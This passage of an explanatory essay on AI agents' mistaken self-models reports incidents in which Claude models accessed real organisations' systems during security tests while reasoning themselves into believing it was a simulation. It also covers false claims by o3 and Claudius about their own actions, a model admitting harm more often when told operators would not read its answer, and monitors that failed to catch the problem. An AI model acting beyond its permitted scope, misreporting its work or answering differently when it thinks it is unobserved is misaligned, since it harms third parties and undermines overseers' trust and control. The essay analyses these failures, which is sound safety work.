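| Method | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini asked directly, scenes described from the viewer's position | 34.4% | – |
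| Gemini asked directly, scenes described from another position | 24.4% | – |
| Two stages, a few core facts | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Two stages, full description | 50.0% | 50.7% |

The questions had three or four possible answers, so guessing would score between 25% and 33%. Gemini did hardly better than that when asked directly, and the best version of the two-stage method was right about half the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42% as the starting accuracy, which matches neither direct result.)

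The low scores are weaker evidence of the illusion than they seem. In the first stage, Gemini identified the direction B was facing in only 59.7% of cases, and in 50.9% with sound. A model that doesn't know which way B is facing will often misjudge B's view, even if it understands that B can't see behind itself. The two-stage method also uses a second model, so the improvement may not all come from modelling B's senses. If it did, adding sound should have helped, because B depends on sound whenever A is out of sight, but accuracy was slightly lower with sound in both comparisons.

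The test also concerns only what someone else can see. A model could fail it while being right about its own camera, or pass it and still claim to have read a missing attachment.

### Real systems taken for a simulation

A model can also make the reverse error and assume that its actions have no real effects when they do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a mistake that neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had noticed.

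Anthropic's first explanation was that the models believed what they had been told and mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. If so, they applied the immediacy assumption to their prompt, treating a false sentence as fact when it was only a percept. Anthropic called the belief arguably reasonable because designers of such tests often include realistic details.

The three models involved did not all make the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. It was mistaken about what it was permitted to do. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was looking at a complete replica, but later changed its mind and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its surroundings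 might be real, then reasoned its way back to believing that it was in a simulation. It took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged them.

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation in a later, longer assessment, which also reported a fourth incident. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

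The strongest evidence for bias is that Mythos 5 judged the same results differently when it saw them without the history of the incident. Anthropic gave fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described about 1% of them that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

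A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, because its instructions said so, and each new sign is three times as likely if the systems are real. After five independent signs, the probability that they are real is

(0.01 × 3^5) / (0.01 × 3^5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.71.

If the model instead decides each time that a very good simulation would include exactly this detail, no detail is evidence for either view and the probability stays at 0.01. The research model's hypothesis of a complete replica of the internet had this problem, because the replica would also contain almost anything the model could find.

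But Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation may not be why it continued. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. At one point, when it saw stronger signs that the situation was real, the share of continuations in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted against the original targets in about 45% of continuations, much as before. In another test, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%. An agent that considered both how likely and how severe the harm was would have stopped at either estimate.

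The model's stated beliefs sometimes affected its actions. When Mythos 5 was told outright in a result that the target was on the public internet, it never continued by the original route, although in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the input, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The model's recent actions seem to have influenced it more than the reminder did.

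Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on other models to classify the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to do its own investigation.

### Mistaken self-model or imitation of people?

Models like o3 and Claudius may have a mistaken internal representation of their own abilities that guides what they do. Or they may only be writing what a person in their position would write, without any view about themselves.

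Imitation explains some of the claims very well. One user reported that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. A person given the same task could have said this truthfully, but nobody would believe it from o3, which had nothing obvious to gain by saying it. The claim about the blazer and tie is similar, because a model trying to deceive its customers would have said something more believable.

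Critics of this explanation reply that training could reward such claims even if users don't believe them, because the grader may be another model that rewards apparent effort. This would help explain why Transluce found more false claims in the reasoning models than in the GPT models, although all learned from human text. But a habit rewarded in training need not involve any belief either. The reply therefore counts against pure imitation without showing that the models have a mistaken self-model.

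*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* takes a position in between. It argues that a language model predicts which world best fits its input, and that a model whose predictions have effects comes to predict itself as well. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I will grab that glass" is an action for someone with a working arm, because she grabs the glass whenever she expects to. Claudius's "I will email security" counted as an action because the software would at least try to send the email. "I will deliver your order" did not, because nothing would carry it out. On this account, Claudius was wrong about which of its predictions its interface could make true.

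The essay's main evidence comes from Google DeepMind researchers' tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often recognised a scenario as artificial and still behaved unethically in about a quarter of those cases, once writing that the bad behaviour "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay takes this to mean that the model was completing a scene, but Gemini could also have concluded, correctly, that nobody would be harmed. In other work the essay cites, changing the identity described in a model's instructions affected its behaviour about as much as changing its goal. If so, a model may have no settled self-model to be mistaken about and may take one from whatever character its instructions describe.

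These explanations are hard to separate by watching an agent, because it acts by writing. Claudius's emails to the security team could have come from a model that was truly alarmed or from one playing an alarmed shopkeeper.

Experiments could better distinguish these explanations. One is to ask the model in a fresh conversation whether it has a laptop. If it answers no there but yes in the middle of a task, it has the right information and isn't using it, as when Mythos 5 misjudged results it could judge correctly in isolation. Another is to change the agent's character while keeping its tools the same. If an agent described as a shop owner offers to deliver things in person and one described as an inventory program never does, the claim comes from the role. A third is to give the model a task in which the claimed ability would save a lot of work. A model that counts on having a laptop should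 plan to use it, whereas one that is only imitating people may mention the laptop and then ask the user to run the code.

Questioning a model is less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. Its answers also changed with the wording of the question. Examining the model's internal activity suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

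The false claims by o3 and o3-mini probably have several causes. o3's claim about the MacBook looks like imitation, its claims about running code could be a habit from training with tools, and o3-mini's assurance to Halstead and Westover looks like a lie. Claudius's false claims are harder to classify because nobody ran these experiments on it at the time.

Engineers can catch many false reports without knowing why a model makes them. The software that controls the model from outside records every tool call, so it can compare "I ran the tests" with the log and reject the claim if the tests never ran. This check would not have exposed the mistake in the security tests, because a log records what an agent did, not whether the computer at the other end was real. The people who ran those tests also believed the false claim in the instructions they wrote. When Anthropic later tried a new monitor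 that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor also concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated.
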